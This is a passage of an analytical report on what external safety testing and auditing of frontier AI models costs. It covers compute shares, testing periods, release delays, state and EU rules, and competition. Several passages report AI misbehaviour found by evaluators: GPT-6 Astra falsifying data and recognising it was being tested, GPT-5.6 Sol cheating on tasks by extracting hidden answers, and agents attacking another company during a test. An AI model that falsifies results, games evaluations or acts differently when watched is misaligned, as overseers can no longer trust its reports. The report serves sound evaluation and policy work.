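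The figures being compared also have to cover the same length of time. Alexander's $25 million is an annual figure, so comparing it with one quarter's revenue makes testing look four times as expensive as comparing it with a full year's revenue at the same pace. Comparing it with Anthropic's $895 billion of purchase and lease commitments would make testing look too cheap, because those payments are spread over many years.

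Pay is another useful comparison, since developers and evaluators compete for the same people. Alexander notes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had offered individual AI researchers as much as $1 billion. Alexander's annual testing budget would be 2.5% of a $1 billion offer.

### What Anthropic discloses about safety spending

Anthropic's securities filing is the most detailed public account of a frontier developer's finances, but it gives little help in finding the cost of external testing. Tom's Hardware describes the three main costs as serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Payments to evaluators could be included in any of these without noticeably changing the total. Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety, although the filing does commit the company to embedded evaluators.

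About 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12%. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capabilities equally.

Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that safety here includes alignment (making models behave as intended) and interpretability (studying how they work inside) as well as evaluation. Anthropic gave no separate figure for evaluation or for tests by outsiders.

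If the 6% share from the July week was typical and applied to the whole $5.93 billion, Anthropic used about $356 million of computing for safety in six months. External testing at $25 million a year would cost $12.5 million over the same period, or 3.5% of that amount. This comparison is rough, and the real figure for safety computing may be lower because the $5.93 billion includes internal uses other than AI research.

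Computing is also an incomplete measure of safety spending. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing. External testing often does too. In the illustrative programme above, computing for the evaluators is only about 8% of the total cost, so a developer could double its outside testing with little effect on safety's share of computing.

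These figures may become easier to trust. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to have embedded evaluators monitor measurements of this kind. If the evaluators also published how much computing outsiders used, readers would no longer have to guess the amount.

### When testing costs more than training

Even modest tests can be a noticeable expense for a small developer. Wilson's $235,000 would add 4.7% to a $5 million training budget, and one laboratory trial at Active Site's price would add 38%. The full illustrative programme would roughly double the cost of the model. Such a developer may not need all these tests if its model is much less capable than frontier models. A later section covers whether the expense puts it at a competitive disadvantage.

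*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes Pythia, a family of 16 small language models released with 154 checkpoints each so researchers could study how models change during training. Testing all 2,464 checkpoints could cost more than the original pretraining because there are so many of them. A developer that wanted outsiders to examine only the finished models would pay far less.

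The Well, a collection of scientific datasets, is expensive to use for a different reason. Researchers use it to test methods for simulating physical systems such as exploding stars, and each test involves training a model from scratch. One training run takes 12 hours on an H100 and costs $30. Testing one design thoroughly takes 80 runs, or $2,400. Neither project was a safety assessment, but both show that testing a model can cost much more than training it.

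### Comparisons with audits and legal departments

As a rough comparison, a frontier developer that spent $25 million a year on external testing would be paying about as much as some very large companies pay their auditors. Enron paid Arthur Andersen that amount for auditing. The sum also falls within the range of yearly contributions to the fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed, and they compared those contributions to large American companies' audit fees.

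External testing can be a bigger burden than its fee suggests, because the company's own staff also have to respond to the evaluators. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Alexander, makes this objection using the example of Facebook's legal department. The department had about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but the post argues that it slows the business by much more than that. Evaluators could have a similar effect if engineers have to wait for their approval or spend time explaining decisions to them.

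The comparison is limited because lawyers handle contracts, patents and lawsuits as well as checking products, so their share of the workforce does not measure testing. The blog also does not estimate how much Facebook's lawyers slow it down, and says that preventing problems may be worth the delay.

Alexander replied in the comments on Strange Loop Canon that he had already reported a tenfold higher estimate to allow for such friction. Ten times $25 million is $250 million a year, which is more than the cost of the entire $174 million training run but about 2% of what Anthropic would spend in a year on computing for training, research and internal use at its early 2026 pace. The multiplier came from informal conversations, and neither writer measured the friction, which depends largely on whether anyone has to wait for the testers to finish.

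## Does external testing delay releases?

External testing rarely seems to delay releases. When frontier developers held models back in 2025 and 2026, they cited their own safety work, a security incident or a government order, rather than outside testers needing more time. Those testers usually got three days to three weeks with a model before launch.

### Testing, fixing and waiting

People often blame testing for delays that have other causes. Running the tests takes time, but fixing the problems they reveal can take longer, and that work is needed whoever finds them. A finished model may also be held up for other reasons, such as a shortage of computers to serve it.

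Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and needs 14 days for its own checks and launch preparations. External testers who start the same day and need 10 days add no delay. If they need 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, testing delays the release by two weeks, from 15 to 29 March.

Now suppose the testers find a way round the safeguards during the ten-day test. Engineers take a week to fix it and the testers take three days to check the fix, so the model comes out on 21 March, six days late. The flaw caused this delay, and without the test the developer might have had to make the same fix after launch, with customers already using the model.

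External testers can avoid delaying a release by starting on an earlier version of the model, but this suits some tests better than others. A model's knowledge of virology may change little in the last weeks of training, whereas developers often adjust safeguards until shortly before launch. Safeguard testers therefore need a nearly final version, which exists only when the company is otherwise almost ready to release it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also warns that a model may change so much during a test lasting 20 business days that the results no longer apply to the released version.

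Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough, with oversight from a board committee. External testers can give the company a reason to delay a release, but they cannot order it to do so.

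### How long testers get

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months for GPT-4 but now got days, sometimes less than a week, for new models. OpenAI said it still prioritised safety, through automated tools and tests of nearly final models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and that the shorter periods applied to OpenAI's own staff as well as outside groups.

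OpenAI could improve GPT-4's safeguards and build products around it during the six months of testing, so the testing did not necessarily delay the release by six months. The long period also gave testers a chance to develop new methods. By July 2026, some testers were telling Axios they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected published access periods up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and miclchen checked only some entries, so individual figures may be wrong. The table gives a selection from that list and adds more recent periods that METR, OpenAI and SecureBio have disclosed.

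| Model and release date | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
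| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

These periods are much shorter than GPT-4's six months, but they have not fallen steadily since. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024, three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025 and ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). It also had three weeks with o3 in the same month that the Financial Times reported tests lasting days, so a developer may give some testers much more time than others. The list leaves out tests whose length neither the developer nor the tester published, and those could have been shorter or longer.

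All the periods in the table are shorter than the 20 business days that both the EU's code of practice and the evaluators' own standard recommend for many assessments. The period for GPT-5 came closest. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, four weeks after METR's access began.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists the access it received, including the final model and its unedited reasoning, but not how long it had to test the model. OpenAI called the run-up to the model's general release its "most extensive evaluation period yet" and reported part of this effort in computing time instead of days. It says it used over 700,000 chip-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which would take about 29 days on 1,000 chips or about three days on 10,000.

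How quickly external testers can work depends partly on how much the developer lets them use the model. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit. A test that needs 3,000 rollouts would take ten days with a limit of 300 a day, but only one day if the developer raised the limit to 3,000.

More computing power cannot replace time to think, however. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, two of them with a high usage limit, according to OpenAI's system card. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the two highest reasoning settings, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41% and 51% of samples. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence that the model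 was well behaved. Another 10,000 runs of the same test would not have solved this problem. Apollo might have needed to design a more realistic test, which would take researchers time.

### Models that developers held back

In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed the release of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, saying the company needed time for additional safety tests. OpenAI released it on 5 August. Outside reviewers of OpenAI's methods had prompted several changes before the release, so the review may have contributed to the delay, but Altman did not mention it.

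The US government restricted models from two developers in June 2026. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the Trump administration ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, according to Tech Brew. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June to trusted partners only (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). OpenAI sent the White House a list of customers and received feedback on it, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

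Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed* gives 9 July as the date of general release, 13 days after the limited launch. OpenAI says expert organisations and partners helped test and strengthen the model's defences during the preview. The government was vetting customers at the same time, so this testing may have added no delay. A limited launch also lets a developer earn some money while testing continues, although the first customers use a model whose safeguards are still being tested.

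OpenAI's own tests led to a clearer slowdown two months later. On 7 August 2026 the company announced it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. It said it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

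The Hugging Face incident had already forced OpenAI to tighten its security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, during which the company strengthened its research systems and expanded monitoring. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Monitoring is also a continuing expense, as OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

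OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists changes that include stricter isolation of the model, encryption of its checkpoints and an alignment test that it must pass before internal use. OpenAI had not published an earlier release date, so the delay could have been more or less than 27 days. Even with this slowdown, Apollo had only three days to test the model and SecureBio had four, though a nearly final version may not have existed much earlier.

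More slowdowns may follow. In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Such requirements can include better monitoring, stronger security and more internal tests, so external testing would not necessarily cause any delays.

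### Do launch dates shorten tests?

External testing seems to be shortened to fit a launch date more often than it delays one. For example, Apollo received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken significant time to develop. Anthropic released the model on 5 February without that assessment.

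METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, but published its review on 12 March, five weeks after the release. The review could influence Anthropic's later decisions but not the launch date. Similarly, OpenAI's outside red teamers continued to test GPT-4o until late June 2024, about six weeks after its launch.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was inconclusive, but this did not stop the limited launch. METR was trying to estimate the length of tasks the model could complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a human. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. Counting these attempts as failures gave an estimate of about 11 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered neither number reliable. Instead, it used other test scores from OpenAI and the general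 trend in AI progress to judge that the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors. METR published this conclusion on the day of the limited launch.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing periods result from evaluators' dependence on developers for access.

However, testers probably influence releases more than the public evidence shows. Developers rarely announce a release date months in advance, so they can postpone a launch without outsiders noticing. They can also include time for testing in the original schedule. If OpenAI scheduled GPT-5's release to give METR four weeks, METR affected the date even though nobody announced a delay. Confidentiality agreements may also hide cases in which a company abandoned a model because of an evaluator's findings.

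### What a two-week delay could cost

Delay could cost a large developer far more than the testing itself. Anthropic's revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 works out to $185 million a day. Suppose a new model would raise that by 5%, which is an invented figure, and outside testing postpones its release by two weeks:

$17 billion ÷ 92 days = about $185 million a day

$185 million × 5% × 14 days = about $129 million

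The result depends heavily on how much income the new model adds and how long testing holds it up.

| Extra revenue from the new model | 3-day delay | 2-week delay | 4-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5.5 million | $26 million | $52 million |
| 5% | $28 million | $129 million | $259 million |
| 10% | $55 million | $259 million | $517 million |

These sums overstate the loss, because the company would avoid the cost of serving the extra customers. If it normally keeps 85 cents of each dollar after that cost, the $129 million in revenue is worth about $110 million. Some of the income is also only postponed. A business that signs a one-year contract two weeks late still pays for a year. If three-quarters of the $129 million arrived later, the permanent loss of revenue would be about $32 million. But a customer that chose a rival's model during those two weeks might not come back.

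At 5%, half a day of delay would cost about as much as the entire $5 million testing programme in the previous section. A developer that wants to save money therefore has more reason to shorten the delay than to negotiate lower fees. It could pay for more evaluators, higher usage limits and engineers to answer questions quickly, if these would let the testers finish sooner.

The calculation leaves out the benefits of finding a problem before launch. If two extra weeks of testing cost $129 million and prevented a failure that would have cost $1 billion, they would pay for themselves as long as the chance of that failure was at least 13%. Nobody knows the real probability, and people outside the company could bear part of the harm from an accident.

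### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, argues that testing just before release comes too late. "A smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already," he wrote in a post quoted by Axios. The Hugging Face incident supports his argument, because OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, before any public release of the main model involved. METR's January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made a similar case.

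Starting earlier can also shorten the wait before release. If external testers need 20 business days and spend 15 of them building and correcting their tests on earlier checkpoints, they need only five with the final model. A developer with no other work left before release would then wait one week instead of four. In the 5% illustration, the three weeks saved are worth about $194 million. If the developer's own final checks take two weeks and run at the same time, the external testing adds no delay.

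The evaluators would need to stay longer, which would cost more in salaries and supervision. But in the previous section's illustration, six embedded evaluators cost about $1.7 million for four months, including the developer's staff time. That is less than five hours of delay would cost at the 5% rate.

Early testing works only if somebody also checks the final model. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports complaints in 2025 that OpenAI ran some safety checks on earlier versions rather than the ones it released. Evaluators could repeat a small set of important tests on the final version and investigate further if the results changed.

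Testing during training can also cause delays. If evaluators find dangerous behaviour halfway through a run, the developer may have to stop and change the training, leaving expensive chips idle or moving them to other work. But finding the same behaviour a week before launch could be worse, because the developer might have to repeat weeks of training.

METR also runs assessments that are not tied to release dates. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists exercises from February to March and August to October 2026. METR recommends examining incidents inside the developer, whether the developer's agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. These assessments can delay a launch only if the developer decides to wait for them. But a developer could release a much more capable model the week after an assessment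 ends, so evaluators would still need to test major new models.

METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 combined the two approaches. During its ten business days with the model, METR tested whether using it would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. METR also considered whether AI had already done so during the model's development, which could not be determined by testing only the finished model.

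## What do laws that call for outside testing add to the cost?

Laws have so far added little to what developers pay for external testing. The EU expects outsiders to test the most powerful models, but only under a code that companies choose to sign. From 2028 Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, mainly to check whether they follow their own safety rules, which takes much less work than testing a model. There seems to be no official estimate of what either rule will cost developers. California has published estimates, but they cover the state's own spending.

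| Rule | Status | Outside work | Who pays | Official estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | Tests of models, with exceptions | Usually the developer or the evaluator's donors | None known |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from January 2028 | Yearly audit of compliance | The developer | None known |
| California SB 813 | Law, with certification rules due by January 2028 | None required | Whoever orders an assessment | State costs "unknown, potentially significant" (earlier version) |
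| California AB 1405 | Law, with a register due by January 2029 | None required | Auditors pay to register | $5–10 million a year for the state (2025 version) |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June 2026 | Audit twice a year | Presumably the developer | None known |
| US government testing agreements | Voluntary, announced in May 2026 | Tests before and after release | Presumably taxpayers, for the testers' work | None known |

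### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. At the computing price used earlier, a training run of that size costs about $17 million, so the threshold leaves out most small developers. One way to fulfil these duties is to follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Charnock and colleagues quote an appendix that requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models.

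The code allows two exceptions. A developer can go without outside tests if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. It can also go without them if it started looking for qualified evaluators early and found none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Smaller companies can ask the EU's AI Office for support.

Frontier developers already use outside testers, so the code mainly means longer tests for them. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, which would cost $24,000 if three evaluators each charged $250 an hour. The code suggests 20 business days for many assessments, which would cost $120,000 at the same rate. The extra $96,000 would matter much less to a frontier developer than a delayed launch.

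The EU can also check models itself. TNW reports that the EU set up a panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026. The panel can alert the European Commission to a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU, which allows the Commission to investigate. A third of the members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. Answering these demands would take staff time, even if the developer paid the experts nothing.

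### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois had enacted SB 315 by early July 2026, with public support from OpenAI and Anthropic. California and New York, the other two states with similar frontier AI laws, do not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit requirement to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue. The operations count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less computing than that, so the law would not treat them as frontier models. But a company needs only one model above the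 threshold to be covered.

Few models exceed the threshold today. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of audits should grow more slowly, because each company needs one audit a year however many models it has. Crowell & Moring also notes that the law covers any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, wherever the company is based.

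From January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. An auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied, describes any important departures and assesses its internal controls, including whether the managers responsible have enough authority. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

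The developer pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require auditors to read this material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying, which would slow the work. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

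From January 2027, large frontier developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law. The law does not specify the amount.

The fines are small for large developers. A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic took in about $3 million in revenue every 23 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A large developer is therefore more likely to comply to protect its reputation than to avoid the fine.

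Under the law, a company's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the company must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved with each new frontier model. The law does not directly require outside testing. If a company promises in its framework to have outsiders test every major model, the auditor can check that the tests took place. A company that promises less has less to pay for and fewer commitments to be audited, so the law could discourage ambitious promises.

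### Certification in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law creates a state designation for "independent verification organisations", auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. A state agency must write the application requirements, approval criteria and procedures for suspending an organisation by 1 January 2028. The deadline applies to these rules, so the first approvals could come later.

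SB 813 does not require developers to hire one of these organisations. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework. A developer that hires one of the organisations may pay it market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the findings.

An early version of SB 813 gave developers a stronger reason to pay for certification. If an approved organisation had certified a model, a court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators later removed this provision. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the outcome. Legislators also removed a power to charge the organisations fees, so taxpayers will probably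 cover the cost of approving them.

The state's estimates for SB 813 are vague and predate the final version. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) repeats an estimate of "unknown, potentially significant" costs to the Department of Justice, which would have approved the organisations under an earlier draft. It also warns of extra court cases, with staff costs of about $10,500 per eight-hour court day. Much of that concern came from the presumption that legislators later removed.

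A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set it up by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out "covered" audits, which concern compliance with state law. Auditors will pay a yearly fee, and the state can investigate them and remove them from the register.

The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives the best official estimate for any of these laws, putting the cost of this register at $5 million to $10 million a year for software, staff and handling complaints. The estimate is for an earlier version with weaker enforcement, so the final register could cost more.

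Developers may pay part of this through higher audit prices. If fees covered the whole $5 million to $10 million and only 40 auditors registered, each would owe $125,000 to $250,000 a year. With 1,000 auditors, each would owe $5,000 to $10,000. The lower fees are more plausible because the register is not limited to auditors of frontier models, but even $10,000 could matter to an academic group that does one audit a year.

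Legislators also relaxed a limit on companies hiring their auditors. The 2025 version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, while the final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. This should make auditors easier to recruit, since some may later want to work for a developer, but it also gives those auditors a reason to be lenient.

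### Federal proposals and voluntary agreements

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the federal government's testing centre, CAISI, would license verification organisations, and each large frontier developer would have to retain one twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

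The federal draft would require more work than the Illinois law. Besides checking compliance, the organisation would assess whether the developer's framework, management and safeguards were adequate. A company that followed a weak framework could pass a compliance check but not this assessment. Judging adequacy also takes more technical expertise than checking compliance and may require new tests.

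A developer might not have to pay for both a state and a federal audit. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own if the federal law requires equivalent audits and incident reports. California's SB 813 similarly directs the state to accept existing audits where possible.

Anthropic has called for compulsory testing as well as audits. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a qualified third party should test every model above a computing threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed. Anthropic also suggested funding evaluators' work with government money or a pooled fund to keep them independent.

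The US government already tests some models by agreement. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, according to carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI had found vulnerabilities that the companies later fixed. Developers still have to provide access and answer questions for these tests.

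Critics of these agreements worry more about time than fees. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that innovation could "move at the speed of Washington". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wanted reviews to take a few days or weeks. A legal time limit would address this concern, but a very short one would leave evaluators with too little time to test, as they have now.

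The promise by executives of six developers to work with outside auditors or evaluators is also voluntary. China has required security assessments of many public-facing AI services since 2023, but Carvao notes that the country's system is closely tied to control of information, so it is a poor guide to the cost of safety testing elsewhere.

### Why an audit costs less than new tests

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. A compliance auditor would look for a dated record of the test, check that the results reached the right manager and confirm that the company approved the release afterwards. The auditor would mostly read documents and interview staff. An evaluator testing the model itself would need biologists, suitable questions, computing power and perhaps a version of the model without safeguards.

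Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from documenting safety processes to showing that they work as intended. But a company can follow its process exactly and still miss a danger. If the biology test in the example is saturated or badly designed, the company may learn little about the model from running it.

The price of a compliance audit will depend on how closely the auditor examines the company. The table uses invented team sizes, with auditors at $250 an hour. It assumes the developer's staff work one hour, at $200, for every two hours the auditors work.

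| | Brief audit | Extensive audit |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 4 people for 6 weeks | 10 people for 26 weeks |
| Auditors' hours | 960 | 10,400 |
| Auditors' fees | $240,000 | $2.6 million |
| Developer's staff time | $96,000 | $1.04 million |
| Total | $336,000 | $3.64 million |

The testing programme illustrated earlier costs $4.8 million for a first model and about $2.6 million for each later one. A developer that released three models in a year would pay about $10 million, roughly 30 times the cost of the brief audit and almost three times that of the extensive one.

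### Four levels of assurance

An audit can also be more or less thorough, depending on how much the auditor has to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this.

| Level | How the auditor works | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the company's information and mainly assesses a particular system | Yes, this is the best current practice |
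| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust and examines a wider range of systems and processes | No |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | No |

The levels have no official prices, but examples can suggest how the cost might grow. An AAL-1 assessment by three people over two weeks would take 240 hours and cost $60,000 at $250 an hour. If AAL-2 needed a team like Apollo's at OpenAI, it would cost $960,000, or 16 times as much, not counting the developer's own staff time.

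Part of the increase comes from examining a whole company instead of one system. Deep access to a small area can be fairly cheap. Charnock and colleagues report that METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic took one person three weeks (120 hours) and examined only some of the company's systems for monitoring its AI agents. At $250 an hour, that time would be worth $30,000.

Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels, so any price for them would be a guess. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to find out whether the company had hidden a model or altered its records, and more interviews alone could not establish that. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that donors, governments and developers pay for research and trials to make these levels practical and affordable.

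Requiring more frequent testing also raises the cost. The same proposal warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and software. It recommends combining periodic deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Six people working all year would cost about $3 million at the same rate, so such a requirement would cost much more than a brief yearly audit.

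### Are there enough auditors?

Industry groups have objected that compulsory audits would be expensive and that few people are qualified to do them. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said auditors lacked common procedures, professional rules and the resources for complex audits. The California Board of Accountancy expected audits under AB 1405 to vary widely in quality and cost.

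Cost is a weak objection to compulsory verification for the largest developers. An audit of a company's records would need far less computing than the $400,000 worth used in the Hugging Face investigation, a figure that TNW notes critics can now cite.

The shortage of auditors is more serious, though how serious depends on what the law requires. If ten developers each needed a yearly audit, brief audits would take 9,600 hours in total, or about five people working full time, while extensive ones would take 104,000 hours, or 52 people. That would be a large share of the few hundred specialists who now do independent safety testing, most of whom already have other work. However, accountants and security auditors could do much of a compliance audit, and *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that organisations form consortia when none has all the skills an audit needs.

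Supporters of mandatory audits reply that steady demand would create more auditors. An evaluator that expects the same audits every year can hire and train people in advance. Illinois gave auditors about 18 months' notice, and California's register comes a year later. The California committee that analysed SB 813 read the industry's letter as evidence that the main obstacle was a lack of rules on who may audit and what standards apply. SB 813 and AB 1405 are meant to provide some of those rules.

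The reply is stronger for extensive audits than for brief ones. Ten brief audits would bring in $2.4 million a year across the whole market, less than a third of what METR spent in 2024. That would hardly pay for many new specialists. Ten extensive audits would bring in $26 million, enough to support several organisations. But the people those organisations trained might be experts in checking records and management controls. If a law also required new tests, the work would still require virologists, security researchers and others who can find out what a model can do.

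## Do testing costs favour large developers or change how they compete?

Testing fees probably do little to protect large developers, because training a frontier model costs far more than testing it. Delay is more likely to affect competition. A developer that holds a model back for outside testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, even when both would earn more if both tested. The evidence is mostly arguments and mathematical models. Nobody seems to have published a study of how testing costs have changed the number of AI developers or their market shares.

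### Does a fixed bill keep small developers out?

Some testing costs don't depend on the developer's size. A laboratory trial needs as many participants for a small developer's model as for a large one's. The $5 million programme in the earlier example would add about 29% to the cost of a training run at the EU's threshold for systemic risk, compared with about 2.9% for the $174 million run. Small developers also compete with large ones for the same few evaluators.

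Wilson replies that training costs concentrate the market and that testing costs too little to add much. She points to Inflection AI, Adept and Character AI, three start-ups that larger companies had partly absorbed by 2024, when external testing in the United States was voluntary. These deals show that the market can concentrate without testing rules, but they don't rule out a further effect from such rules.

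Exemptions weaken the objection too. The Illinois audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, for which even the extensive audit described earlier would cost about 0.7% of revenue. The EU's threshold is based on the amount of computing instead, so a start-up with investors' money but few customers could cross it. Such mid-sized companies have the best case for help. In *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, Rehse, Valet and Walter propose that developers pay for independent red teaming, with legislators offering start-ups and small businesses cheap capital or grants to cover the cost.

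Large developers may gain more from shaping the rules than from their ability to pay. In September 2026, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks for internal controls, a team to check them, a board committee, and an outside auditor or evaluator. The commentary *Incumbent Advantage* argues that these companies already have all four. If the accord became law, they would comply at little extra cost, while open-weight and mid-sized developers would have to put all four in place from scratch. However, a revenue threshold like Illinois's would exempt most of those developers.

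Secrecy can also favour companies with good connections, because a small developer cannot easily prepare for a review whose criteria it has not seen. In August 2026 the White House agreed with leading developers on a voluntary system for reviewing new models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only a handful of companies attended the briefing and that the administration did not plan to publish the text.

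### Two developers and one test

Delay can discourage testing even when the fee is tiny. In a simple example, two equally strong developers are about to release new models. If neither uses outside testers, each earns 10, in any unit of money. Testing costs a developer 0.1 and saves it 1 by preventing incidents. If only one developer tests, it also releases later than its rival and loses 2 of its earnings to that rival.

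Both test: 10 − 0.1 + 1 = 10.9 each

One tests alone: 10 − 0.1 + 1 − 2 = 8.9 for the tester, and 10 + 2 = 12 for the rival

| A developer's earnings | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 10.9 | 8.9 |
| It skips testing | 12 | 10 |

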